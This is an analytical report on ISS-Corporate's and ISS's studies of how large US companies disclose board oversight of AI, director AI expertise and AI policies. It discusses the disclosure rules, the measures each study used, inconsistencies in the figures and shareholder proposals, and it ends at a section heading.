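# ISS-Corporate's studies of how S&amp;P 500 boards disclose oversight of AI

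## Who produces these studies, and what can company filings show?

Since March 2024 the advisory firm ISS-Corporate has published counts of how many large American companies tell shareholders that the board of directors oversees artificial intelligence. So far, most do not. *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* puts the figure for 2025 at 22% of the S&P 500. Some of the counts also cover directors with a background in AI and written company policies on its use.

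The S&P 500 is a stock index of about 500 of the largest companies listed in the United States. Some of the later counts also cover the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies that includes most of the S&P 500.

Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive and supervises management but does not run the business day to day. Small committees of directors do much of the board's detailed work. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, and at many companies it also oversees risks such as cyberattacks. Some companies, especially banks, have a separate risk committee, and some have a technology committee. No single committee is the standard choice for overseeing AI. In *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, ISS-Corporate's write-up of its first study, Nikitas found that companies that assign AI to a committee usually expand the duties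 of an existing one, such as an audit committee that took on cybersecurity a few years earlier, a technology committee, or a committee for public policy and environmental and social risk.

ISS-Corporate looked for this information in proxy statements (filing code DEF 14A), which US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and send to shareholders before the annual meeting. A proxy statement describes the directors and their careers, the board's committees, executive pay and the matters up for a vote. These filings are useful to researchers because nearly every company in the index files one each year, and anyone can read them and repeat the count.

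### What the rules require

A company that asks shareholders to elect directors must disclose "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight of the registrant", according to eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*. The company might describe how the board administers this oversight, and it must explain how the board's role affects its leadership structure. The SEC introduced the requirement in December 2009 through a rule called *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements*. The requirement is now in Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K, which lists what companies must disclose outside their financial statements.

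Orrick's *Comment Letter Trend* (2023) cites SEC guidance from 2009 that gave companies flexibility in how they describe their oversight of risk. Nikitas explains that either the whole board or a committee may handle risk. Item 407(h) contains no list of risks. A neighbouring paragraph of Item 407 requires companies to say whether they have audit, nominating and compensation committees and to describe briefly what those committees do, but it does not mention risk or technology committees.

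When ISS-Corporate did its first study, no rule required companies to write anything specific about AI, and this was still true in the autumn of 2026. Item 407(h), as in force in August 2026, does not mention AI, and Item 407 was last amended in April 2019, well before the first study.

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the agency on investors' behalf, voted to recommend new guidance on AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in companies' disclosures. It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees it, and report on material uses of it. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025), SEC chairman Paul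 Atkins rejected the idea the same day, arguing that existing rules already require companies to report such things where they are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Another commissioner, Uyeda (2025), thanked the committee in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* and allowed that investors' need for material information may grow as AI spreads through business.

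Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* points out that the recommendation does not bind the SEC, and Atkins repeated his position in that address in 2026. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) still described the recommendation as a proposal, not a Commission rule. If anything, policy is moving toward less disclosure, since Atkins has ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K to cut immaterial disclosure (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The general duty on risk oversight could therefore become narrower.

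The committee proposed that companies disclose the board's mechanisms for overseeing AI, "if any". If the SEC had required this, a company's silence would have been fair evidence that its board had no such mechanism. Without that requirement, readers can't infer from the counts how many boards lack one, because a company may be silent for other reasons.

### ISS and ISS-Corporate

ISS-Corporate belongs to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which began in 1985 as a proxy adviser, a firm that researches company meetings for investors and recommends how to vote. According to its stewardship report (ISS, 2025), ISS helped about 1,600 clients vote at roughly 51,500 shareholder meetings in 2024. Each recommendation follows a voting policy that the client has chosen or written, so ISS sometimes gives different clients opposite advice on the same question.

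Companies pay attention to ISS because its recommendations correlate with large differences in shareholder support. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) found that executive pay proposals ISS opposed at S&P 500 meetings in the first half of 2026 won 28 percentage points less support on average than those it backed. For directors in uncontested elections, the gap was 12.6 points. Some of this difference would exist without ISS, since investors are likely to object to the same pay plans as its analysts, and the comparison cannot separate ISS's influence from investors' own objections. Carter and colleagues work for Teneo, which advises companies, and they conclude that companies should keep paying close attention to ISS.

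ISS-Corporate sells companies advice and software covering governance, pay, sustainability and cyber risk. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of ISS, which advises investors. ISS is part of ISS STOXX, a group owned by the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse. The press release for ISS-Corporate's first study, *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024), advertises a platform that helps businesses "understand and shape the signals they send to institutional investors".

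ISS-Corporate earns money from helping companies with the kind of disclosure it counts, such as a sentence about AI in a proxy statement. Nearly any result has some value as marketing, because a low figure suggests a gap that advisers could fill and a rising one gives the companies left behind a reason to catch up. In a press release, the head of ISS-Corporate, Marija Kramer, cited a vote of nearly 40% for an AI-related shareholder resolution at Apple as proof of investors' interest. Apple's shareholders did vote that way, but the example is also a good argument for hiring a governance adviser.

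ISS-Corporate's commercial interest does not make its numbers wrong. The filings are public, the company published the test it applied in the first study, and it has no commercial reason to favour any particular percentage. The interest is a better reason for caution about the commentary, such as Nikitas's forecast that disclosure would accelerate and that investors would come to expect it.

Critics of ISS also have a broader complaint, older than the AI studies, that one group of companies both sells governance advice to a business and tells that business's shareholders how to vote. A board might buy the advice in the hope of better treatment, or because it worries about what would happen if it did not. ISS-Corporate responds in the standard text of its press releases that the research teams are separate from ISS-Corporate, have no obligation to support any company's proposals, and give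 no company preferential treatment, whether or not it has bought anything. It also says that no remark by an ISS-Corporate employee guarantees a favourable recommendation or rating.

That promise is clear, but it comes from the interested party and concerns votes and ratings. It does not address whether a seller of advice is the best judge of how much advice companies need. The separation also does not cover publicity or some of the data. ISS STOXX's head of communications posted Nikitas's memorandum on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, and ISS-Corporate's summary of its May 2026 paper relies on ISS's annual survey of investors.

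The closest official criticism came on August 5, 2026, when the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge ISS's business. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) explains that ISS's corporate consulting now contradicts the letter's premise, but that the withdrawal is not an enforcement action or a finding that ISS broke the law. The SEC has been investigating ISS's voting advice since March and in September asked a federal court to make ISS hand over clients' voting data, Mijares Torres reported in *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (2026). In late October, the judge seemed reluctant to block the demand, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

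ISS told Mijares Torres that it is committed to cooperating with the SEC, but that handing over the data would expose the firm and its clients to retaliation for protected speech. It announced a court brief making this argument in *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (ISS STOXX, 2026). Several states have also sued ISS. In *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it’s secretly pushing ESG agenda*, Dickerson (2026) reports on the suit by Missouri's attorney general, who alleges that ISS steers investors towards environmental and social causes. These disputes concern voting advice and market power, not the AI counts.

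### The publications

One of the five publications in the series, *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), comes from ISS rather than ISS-Corporate, though the similar names make it easy to mistake for another ISS-Corporate study. Two managers in the group's governance data business wrote it for investors, using the Governance QualityScore, ISS's company-by-company governance dataset and rating.

| Date | Publisher | Period covered | Companies covered |
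|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ISS-Corporate | Proxy statements filed September 2022 to September 2023 | S&P 500 |
| March 2025 | ISS-Corporate | Proxy statements through 2024 | S&P 500 |
| February 2026 | ISS-Corporate | Apparently 2023 to 2025 | S&P 500 |
| March 2026 | ISS's data team | Data as of January 2026 | 3,048 companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 3000 |
| May 2026 | ISS-Corporate | Data through 2025 | S&P 500 and Russell 3000 |

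The period for February 2026 is inferred from a law firm's note, *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (JD Supra, 2026), which repeats ISS figures for those years without naming their source publication. The rows also use different measures. For example, the headline figure in the 2024 and 2025 studies includes any company that discloses board oversight of AI, a director with AI expertise or an AI ethics board.

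### What a filing can and cannot show

All five publications rely on what companies choose to disclose, and companies may do more or less than they disclose. For example, the audit committee of an invented haulage company, Harrow Freight, spends most of three meetings one year on the software that sets prices and plans routes. The directors question the supplier, ask for an independent test and make management switch off one feature. In the next proxy statement, the company's lawyers reuse a sentence they have used for years, saying that the audit committee oversees technology and cybersecurity risk. A researcher who searches the document for AI finds nothing and records no oversight.

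A year later the lawyers notice that competitors mention AI, so they add "including artificial intelligence" to the old sentence. By then the audit committee has moved on to other business and hears one ten-minute briefing on AI. Harrow Freight now counts as a company that discloses board oversight of AI, although its directors did less to oversee it than before.

The test in the first study is easy to pass. Under Nikitas's definition, a company only had to list AI among the topics its board or a committee had evaluated during the year. A stricter test would not have helped much, because a proxy statement seldom lets a reader tell a ten-minute briefing from three hard meetings.

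Companies also seem to write less about risk oversight than they could. Orrick counted at least 36 letters in 2022 in which the SEC asked companies for a fuller discussion of the board's role. Those letters were about risk in general, for which a disclosure rule had existed since 2009. Companies are probably no more forthcoming about AI, where there is no specific rule.

A company that writes about AI runs some legal risk if it gets the facts wrong. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, has said that the agency is reviewing what AI companies tell investors, and Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. This probably discourages companies from making things up, but it does little to discourage true statements with little detail, like Harrow Freight's sentence about the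 briefing its directors received. A sentence about AI oversight is therefore modest evidence that somebody raised the subject with the directors, and no evidence of how well they dealt with it. The absence of such a sentence is even weaker evidence of what the board did.

The publishers do not always distinguish between what companies disclose and what they do. ISS-Corporate uses "disclose" in the title of its 2024 press release, but in the text it counts a company as "having board oversight of AI" once the company has disclosed any of the qualifying facts. ISS's data team goes further and infers from the scarcity of published policies that most companies are adopting AI "in a policy vacuum". Its data cannot support that inference, because a company with a detailed but unpublished internal policy looks the same in the dataset as a company with no policy.

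## What did the 2024 and 2025 studies count and find?

ISS-Corporate's first two studies both report the share of S&P 500 companies whose proxy statements disclose at least one of three things: explicit oversight of AI, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board or similar group. Explicit oversight means that the full board or a named committee oversees AI or considered it during the year.

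Of the disclosures ISS-Corporate counts as board oversight of AI, only explicit oversight fits that label. An AI ethics board is typically a group of managers from several disciplines who review how the company uses AI, and Nikitas acknowledges that it may not be a board-level body. A company also counts if it has a director with AI expertise, even if the board has never discussed AI.

Nikitas did not count what companies wrote about AI in their business strategy, or their executives' AI expertise. A retailer could describe its automated warehouses and hire a machine-learning researcher as chief technology officer without passing any of the tests. An executive who also sat on the board, as most chief executives do, presumably still counted as a director. Rizak and Lomax repeat the three tests in *AI in Focus in 2025* and do not mention the exclusions, but they probably kept them, since they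 present their paper as an expansion of the first study.

### Who counts as an AI expert?

Both studies treat a director as an AI expert if any one of the following applies:

- The director works or has worked for a company in AI or a "relevant industry".
- The director holds or has held a position relevant to the AI industry.
- The director sits on the board of a company in AI or a relevant industry.
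- The director has a certificate in AI.
- The director has a job title related to AI.

Neither paper defines a relevant industry. The term could cover only the few companies that build AI models, or it could also include chips, cloud computing, business software, driverless cars and medical imaging. Any job at such a company is enough. Suppose Harrow Freight, the invented haulage company, has a director who once ran the payroll department of a chipmaker. On a literal reading, she counts as an AI expert, but a colleague who spent three meetings questioning the supplier of the pricing software does not, because he has worked only in haulage and has no certificate.

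ISS-Corporate cannot have applied the test that literally. The chief executive of a technology company nearly always sits on its board, so if all of technology counted as a relevant industry, almost every company in the Information Technology sector would have an expert director. Nikitas found one at only 30% of them, and Rizak and Lomax at 37% in 2024. The researchers must have used a narrower definition, but they did not publish it. Anyone repeating the count from the same filings would have to guess the definition and could easily get a different figure.

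Sources disagree on one of the first study's five criteria. Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog, gives it as "committee or board member with AI oversight", while Nikitas gives it as a position relevant to the AI industry. Under the blog's version, a company could gain an expert simply by putting a director in charge of AI. Rizak and Lomax's list agrees with Nikitas's, so the blog may have worked from a different text or made a mistake.

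### The 2024 study

Nikitas found that just over 15% of the S&P 500 passed at least one test. About 13% had a director with AI expertise, 1.6% disclosed explicit oversight and 0.8% disclosed an AI ethics board. These shares add up to 15.4%, so very few companies can have passed more than one test. In an index of about 500 companies, that is roughly 65 with an expert director, eight with explicit oversight and four with an ethics board.

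The headline figure therefore came almost entirely from directors' backgrounds. Without the director test, the combined measure would have been at most 2.4%. Someone who read only the title of ISS-Corporate's press release would have thought that about 75 large companies had told shareholders their boards oversaw AI, when about eight had. The press release gives the breakdown further down.

Information Technology led the combined measure at 38%, followed by Health Care at 18%. Communication Services and Consumer Discretionary, the sector that includes carmakers, hotels and many retailers, had 15% each. These results largely reflect directors' careers, since 15% of companies in both Health Care and Consumer Discretionary had an expert on the board. According to Cooley PubCo, those experts were concentrated in medical equipment and services in Health Care, and in cars and components in Consumer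 Discretionary. In Information Technology, experts were fairly common across the sector.

Financials had the highest rate of explicit oversight at 4.2%, followed by Information Technology and Health Care at 3.0% each and Industrials at 1.3%, according to Cooley PubCo. Each sector has about 65 to 75 companies, so these percentages correspond to three companies in Financials, two each in Information Technology and Health Care, and one in Industrials, which add up to the index total of eight. One more technology company would have put Information Technology ahead of Financials, so the ranking is very weak evidence about banks and insurers.

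Ethics boards were slightly more common in Communication Services (5%) than in Information Technology (4.5%), but Communication Services is a small sector, and its 5% is probably one company, compared with three in Information Technology.

### The 2025 study

Rizak and Lomax extended the count to 2024 and gave separate figures for 2022 and 2023. The first column below shows the 2024 study's results, and the others show values from the 2025 paper's charts.

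| Share of S&P 500 companies | September 2022 to September 2023 (2024 study) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined measure | Just over 15% | 12.3% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| Director with AI expertise | 13% | 10.5% | 13.7% | 20.5% |
| Explicit oversight | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 14.3% |
| AI ethics board | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

In *Roughly One-Third of Large U.S. Companies Now Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2025), the press release for the study, ISS-Corporate reports that the combined measure grew by more than 84% in one year and more than 150% in two. These rates are consistent with the charts. Growth to 31.6% at these rates means the measure was at most about 17.2% in 2023 and about 12.6% in 2022.

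Explicit oversight grew fastest. Based on the chart's figures, the number of companies disclosing it rose from about 16 in 2023 to about 71 in 2024, while the share with an expert director rose by half. ISS-Corporate counted 31.6% of the index as disclosing board oversight of AI in 2024, but only 14.3% of the index disclosed explicit oversight. The other 17.3%, more than half of the companies counted, were included only because they had an expert director. They had not disclosed that the board or a committee oversaw AI or had considered it.

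Rizak and Lomax interpret the director figures as "a rapid increase of AI proficiency among corporate boards", but the figures could have risen for other reasons. They mention that some companies had begun to list AI in their skills matrices, the tables in which a proxy statement sets out each director's qualifications. A director who had known about AI for years could therefore have been counted for the first time. The unpublished boundaries of "relevant industry" may also have changed. A chipmaker that looked like an ordinary electronics business in 2022 may well have looked like an AI company by 2024, and its former employees would then have been counted as experts even if they had learned nothing new.

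A later ISS-Corporate paper also gives some reason to doubt that boards were rushing to recruit technologists. *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (Desis, Lomax and Mayberry, 2025) looked at the skills of new directors at Russell 3000 companies between 2021 and 2025. Leadership, financial expertise and chief executive experience grew most, while information security and chief information officer experience grew little. This is only indirect evidence, because the review covers many more companies and does not single out AI skills. It also repeats the 84% increase as growth in companies disclosing "some form of board oversight of AI", without mentioning that a director's career was enough for a company to qualify.

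Information Technology again led the combined measure, with 51%. It also had the largest share of companies with an expert director, at 37%, followed by Consumer Discretionary at 31%. Utilities took the lead in explicit oversight with 19%, up from 3% in both 2022 and 2023. The index has only about 30 utilities, so the number rose from one company to about six. Ethics boards stayed rare, with about seven companies in all having one. These were 6% of companies in Information Technology, 5% in Communication Services and 3% in Industrials, which had none in the earlier years.

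### Comparing the two studies

The 15% in the 2024 study falls between the 12.3% and 17.1% that Rizak and Lomax give for 2022 and 2023. The filing window partly explains this, since it covers the end of 2022 and most of 2023. But most large American companies hold their annual meetings in spring, so most of the sample should be proxy statements from 2023, and the result should be close to the 2023 figure.

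The director figures are close, at 13% and 13.7%, but for explicit oversight the 2024 study found half the share that Rizak and Lomax report for 2023. Its 0.8% for ethics boards is higher than their figures for either year, and a difference in dates alone is unlikely to explain that. ISS-Corporate may have reread or reclassified some filings between the studies, and changes in the index's membership could account for a company or two.

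These gaps amount to only a few companies, but they are a good reason to measure growth using only the 2025 paper's figures. By those figures, disclosure grew by 85%, whereas comparing the paper's 31.6% with the earlier 15% would suggest that it more than doubled in a year.

### Errors in the 2025 paper

Rizak and Lomax give three figures for the share of companies that disclosed explicit oversight in 2024: "just under 14%" in the passage on directors, 11% in the passage on committees, and 14.3% in the chart. The press release uses 11%. The difference between 11% and 14.3% is about 16 companies, as many as disclosed explicit oversight a year earlier.

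The wrong numbers may have come from elsewhere in the paper, though the explanations here are guesses. The press release describes the share of companies with an expert director in 2023 as "just under 14 percent", and that figure could have ended up in the wrong sentence. The 11% could be the share of companies that passed without an expert director, which is 11.1% (the combined 31.6% minus the 20.5% with one). Somebody may have mistaken that share for explicit oversight.

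Adding up the three parts does not show whether 11% or 14.3% is right, because they need only total 31.6% or more and do so with either figure. The chart is probably the better source, because it gives all three years to one decimal place and its other values match the text, except for ethics boards (2% in the text, 1.4% in the chart). With either figure, disclosure of explicit oversight at least tripled in a year, but most of the index still did not disclose it.

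The sector results also contain a mistake. Rizak and Lomax list "Communications" second on the combined measure with 37%, then "Communications Services" tied for third with Health Care at 35%, but the classification has only one such sector, Communication Services. One of the two entries may be for Consumer Discretionary, which is missing from the list even though 31% of its companies had an expert director and so must have met the combined measure. It is unclear from the text which label is wrong, so the 2024 figure for Communication Services could be either 35% or 37%.

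### Who on the board got the job?

Rizak and Lomax found that companies that gave oversight of AI to a committee again usually chose an existing one, most often the audit or risk committee. In 2024, however, the full board overtook those committees as the most common overseer overall. More companies than in 2023 also named other committees, including those for public policy, security, and environmental and social impact.

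Rizak and Lomax suggest that companies may have seen a need for higher-level oversight, or may think that the risks of AI extend beyond cybersecurity. The change may also have a simpler explanation, because a company that mentions AI for the first time can write that the full board oversees it without amending a committee's charter or deciding which directors will do the work. According to the chart's figures, at least 55 of the roughly 71 companies with explicit oversight in 2024 had not disclosed it the year before. The change may therefore reflect what first-time disclosers chose to write, with few companies moving AI from a committee to the full board.

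Some of the earlier disclosures were vague too. According to Nikitas, most of the companies with explicit oversight in the first study said their board monitors competitors and investment in products and technology, including AI. That sounds more like business strategy, which the study meant to exclude, than risk oversight.

### Shareholder proposals

The 2025 study also counted shareholder proposals about AI. These are requests that investors submit for a vote at the annual meeting, and they usually do not bind the company even if they pass. Rizak and Lomax counted four in 2023 and 19 in 2024, including proposals that never reached a vote at three companies.

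That is more than a fourfold increase, but its size depends on what counts as a proposal about AI. In *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, a review for the consultancy FTI, Cavé, Hearon and O’Brien (2024) counted seven in 2023 and 16 in the first half of 2024, slightly more than double. They also note that Amazon had faced a proposal about facial recognition and human rights as early as 2019.

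Most of the 2024 proposals asked for outside evaluations or reports on AI's effects in areas such as human rights, misinformation, privacy and copyright. Unions, religious investors and funds with social or environmental aims were among the most frequent proponents. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, filed proposals at Apple, Netflix, Disney and other companies. The Teamsters union asked the restaurant chain Chipotle to report on how automation would affect its workers. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that often opposes social and environmental proposals, submitted a proposal about where companies get their data.

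Only two of the proposals asked directly for a change in the board's responsibilities. One asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to add AI to its audit committee's charter, and the other asked Amazon to create a committee on AI and human rights. Cavé and colleagues found that both were among the least popular of the year, probably because investors thought them too prescriptive.

ISS-Corporate cited a February 2024 vote at Apple on a proposal asking the company to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's official filing lists about 3.3 billion votes in favour and 5.5 billion against, or 37.5% support. A similar proposal at Netflix, which also asked about the board's role in overseeing AI, won 43.3%. The Netflix board called the request vague and said management already briefed it regularly on AI, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal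 attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024).

These votes show that many investors wanted more information. They are weaker evidence that investors wanted boards to reorganise themselves or recruit AI experts, which neither proposal requested. At Comcast, Disney and UnitedHealth, investors withdrew their proposals before a vote after the companies promised fuller disclosure.

Companies received 18 AI shareholder proposals in 2025 and 24 in 2026, according to *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026). None passed in 2026, and those seeking new oversight structures or broader AI governance generally won 4% of the vote or less if they reached a vote. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a rival of ISS.

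## What did the 2026 studies find, and did disclosure fall?

On May 20, 2026, ISS-Corporate published *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*, a paper on what companies had disclosed in 2025. It found that 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI and 24% disclosed AI policies. In the Russell 3000, both figures were 6%. According to *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* (Suljanovic, 2026), the paper also found that 69% of S&P 500 companies had no director with clearly disclosed AI skills, 24% had between one and three, and 6% had four or more. In the Russell 3000, 87% had none.

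Disclosure rose, even though 22% is lower than the previous year's headline figure of 31.6%. The 31.6% was the combined measure, which also counts companies that have a director with AI expertise or an AI ethics board. The 22% cannot be the same measure, because about 31% of the index had an AI-skilled director in 2025, and including those companies would have put the figure at about 31% or higher.

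The comparable measure is explicit oversight, which ISS-Corporate put at either 11% or 14.3% for 2024. Frank and Parikh (2026) also report a rise in *Proxies in Uncharted Waters*, ISS-Corporate's February preview of the season's shareholder meetings, with the share of S&P 500 companies explicitly identifying AI as a matter for board oversight going from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025.

The combined measure probably rose too, although ISS-Corporate does not appear to have published it for 2025. It would have been about 31%, the same as in 2024, if every company with explicit oversight also had an AI-skilled director, and about 53% if none did. The higher end is more likely because few companies passed more than one test in 2024.

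### The figures year by year

| Period | Publication | Explicit oversight, S&P 500 | Director with AI expertise, S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to September 2023 | 2024 study | 1.6% | 13% |
| 2022 | 2025 study | 1.6% | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 2025 study; February 2026 preview repeats the oversight figure | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| 2024 | 2025 study | 11% or 14.3% | 20.5% |
| 2025 | February and May 2026 publications | More than 20%; 22% | About 31% |

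ISS-Corporate has not explained why its first study found 1.6% when its later figure for 2023 is 3.2%, a difference of only about eight companies.

The uncertainty about 2024 matters more. About 16 companies disclosed explicit oversight in 2023, and about 110 did in 2025. If the figure for 2024 was 14.3%, or about 71 companies, the number rose by about 55 in the first year and 39 in the second, so growth was slowing. If it was 11%, or about 55 companies, the number rose by about 39 and then 55, so growth was speeding up. The published figures show a large rise over two years, but they don't establish whether it slowed or sped up.

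The 2025 results may also come from a different method than the earlier ones. For the first two studies, ISS-Corporate read proxy statements itself. The May paper seems to use the Governance QualityScore, the dataset behind ISS's March article.

### How the QualityScore records AI

The QualityScore rates each company's governance from 1 to 10 against others in its region, with 1 meaning the lowest risk. According to ISS STOXX's March 2026 methodology summary, *Governance QualityScore*, the researchers use proxy statements, annual reports, meeting notices and other public documents connected with the annual meeting. They record only what companies disclose and make no estimates.

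ISS STOXX (2025) announced the AI items on October 29, 2025, after both of the earlier ISS-Corporate studies. Ervine (2025), in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*, gives the three new questions for US companies:

- Does the board have oversight over artificial intelligence?
- How many directors have artificial intelligence skills?
- Does the company have policies and procedures related to AI development, deployment and monitoring?

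Companies had from November 10 to 21 to check their entries and submit changes before the new scores came out.

This method could find more disclosure than a search of proxy statements alone, because a company that mentions its board's oversight of AI only in its annual report could now count. Companies can also point out facts that ISS missed, and they have little reason to report mistakes that favour them. The question about directors could raise or lower the figures, because it doesn't define an AI skill, whereas the earlier studies used five criteria, though some were vague.

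For its March article, ISS used January 2026 QualityScore data on 3,048 companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 3000. It found that 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI, 275 (9%) disclosed AI policies and 481 (16%) had at least one director with AI skills. Only 128 (4%) had two or more such directors. ISS reports the 128 in connection with the five sectors with the most AI-skilled boards, so the total for all sectors may be a little higher. ISS warns of a "key-person risk" at companies that rely on one knowledgeable director.

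### Do the March and May figures come from the same data?

The May paper's figures for the Russell 3000 are lower than ISS's for nearly the same companies: 6% versus 8% for oversight, 6% versus 9% for policies, and 13% versus 16% for directors. The most likely explanation is that ISS-Corporate used "Russell 3000" to mean only the companies outside the S&P 500.

That reading is an inference, but arithmetic supports it. The table below subtracts the number of S&P 500 companies implied by the May percentages from the March totals, then divides the remainder by the other 2,548 companies. It treats the S&P 500 as exactly 500 companies.

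| Disclosure | All 3,048 companies (March) | S&P 500 companies (from May percentages) | Remainder | Share of other 2,548 | May figure for "Russell 3000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 245 | 110 | 135 | 5.3% | 6% |
| AI policies | 275 | 120 | 155 | 6.1% | 6% |
| AI-skilled director | 481 | 155 | 326 | 12.8% | 13% |

The figures for policies and directors match after rounding. The oversight figures differ by about five companies, which could be because the data are from slightly different dates. The wording also suggests a match, since Suljanovic describes the May paper's policy count in almost the same terms as the QualityScore question.

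If this is right, the March and May publications present the same dataset, so their agreement does not confirm either of them. The March percentages would be close to the figures for the whole Russell 3000, including large companies. The change from 2024 to 2025 would also be harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the switch to a new dataset.

The director figures are the most doubtful. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), using data that ISS compiled in June 2026, reports that 68% of S&P 500 companies have AI skills among their non-executive directors. That is more than double the May paper's figure, even though the 68% excludes chief executives and other managers who sit on boards.

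New proxy statements filed in the spring can explain some of the increase but probably not all of it, since EY (2026) found that only 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for a director in that season's filings. ISS may have loosened its test, or Morgan Stanley may have used a different ISS dataset with a broader definition.

Morgan Stanley also found that 62% of the almost 700 AI-skilled directors it counted had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier. That is more than 400 directors, yet ISS-Corporate's figure for 2022 implies that only about 50 companies had an AI expert on the board. Much of the apparent growth in expertise must therefore come from directors who were already on boards. Some have no doubt learned about AI since they were appointed, but others may only have been newly described as having AI skills.

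ISS-Corporate does not appear to have published its own count of 2026 proxy statements, so 22% remains its latest figure for board oversight.

### Which sectors disclose most?

ISS's March article and the May paper seem to contradict each other about utilities. ISS warns of a "governance vacuum" in Energy, Utilities and Materials. Suljanovic reports that in the May paper Utilities and Information Technology ranked highest for board oversight, while Financials and Health Care were among the lowest, at about 5% each.

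The main reason is that the two publications calculate different percentages. ISS calculated each sector's share of the 245 companies that disclosed oversight. Nearly 75% came from Industrials, Information Technology, Consumer Discretionary, Financials and Health Care. A sector can supply many of the 245 because it contains many companies, even if only a small proportion of them disclose oversight.

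Suppose, using invented numbers, that 27 of 540 health care companies and nine of 60 utilities disclose AI oversight. Health care companies would then make up 11% of the 245 disclosing companies, and utilities less than 4%. But a utility would be three times as likely to disclose, because the disclosure rate would be 15% for utilities and 5% for health care companies.

The five sectors that ISS singles out also have the most companies in the Russell 3000, and together they probably make up around three quarters of it. If so, their 75% share of oversight disclosures is roughly what we would expect if disclosure were equally common in every sector, and ISS's conclusion that oversight is "highly concentrated" has little support. The same five sectors have 83% of the companies with an AI-skilled director, which suggests slight concentration.

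The May paper's rates are the better guide for how common disclosure is in an industry. They also fit the 2025 study, in which Utilities had the highest rate of explicit oversight. It is less clear which companies the May rates cover. The 5% for Financials and Health Care is close to the average outside the S&P 500, so it probably describes smaller companies.

Suljanovic also reports that Information Technology led on directors' AI expertise, although nearly 70% of the sector's companies disclosed no meaningful AI credentials. That leaves just over 30% with an expert, about the average for the whole S&P 500. A sector could hardly lead the index with an average score, so the 70% figure too probably comes from the wider market.

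Accounts of the May paper differ on which sectors lead in AI policies. ISS-Corporate names Information Technology and Industrials in its online summary, whereas Suljanovic names Information Technology and Utilities. Both put Financials and Health Care near the bottom. One ranking may be for the S&P 500 and the other for the Russell 3000.

ISS-Corporate also writes in the summary that 60% of companies across both indexes did not disclose specific policies. This does not match its own count, in which 76% of the S&P 500 and 94% of the Russell 3000 disclosed none. The 60% may describe a smaller group, such as companies in the leading sectors, but the figure is unusable without an explanation.

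### Are policies a better sign than board oversight?

ISS-Corporate argues that a formal policy is a stronger sign of mature governance than board responsibility alone, because it makes oversight "actionable and tangible". This is plausible. If Harrow Freight, the invented haulage company, announces that its audit committee oversees AI, its staff don't learn what they may do. A policy could require them to test pricing software before using it, and an auditor could later check whether they had.

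But the QualityScore question covers only whether a company has policies and procedures, so a page of general principles could earn the same "yes" as a detailed rulebook. Policies are also written mainly for managers and staff, and a company can adopt a good one without its directors ever discussing it. In the March data, 275 companies disclosed a policy and 245 disclosed board oversight, so at least 30 disclosed a policy but no board oversight. Policies and board oversight are evidence of different things, and neither is obviously a more advanced stage of the other.

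ISS-Corporate also compares policies with directors' skills, and suggests that the market may be in an "awareness-without-action phase", in which companies see that boards need to understand AI but struggle to turn this into formal rules. In the S&P 500, 31% of companies had an AI-skilled director and 24% disclosed a policy. ISS draws a similar conclusion from its March totals, in which 481 companies had an AI-skilled director and 275 disclosed a policy. At least 206 companies therefore had an AI-skilled director but no disclosed policy.

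The gap is between two kinds of disclosure. Proxy statements routinely describe every director's career, so a researcher can find a background in AI even when the company did not intend to write about the subject. Companies can keep their policies internal, however, so the director count could exceed the policy count even if all 481 companies had thorough internal rules. A director's past job is also poor evidence of awareness, since the board may have chosen that person years ago for some other reason.

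### What did investors ask for?

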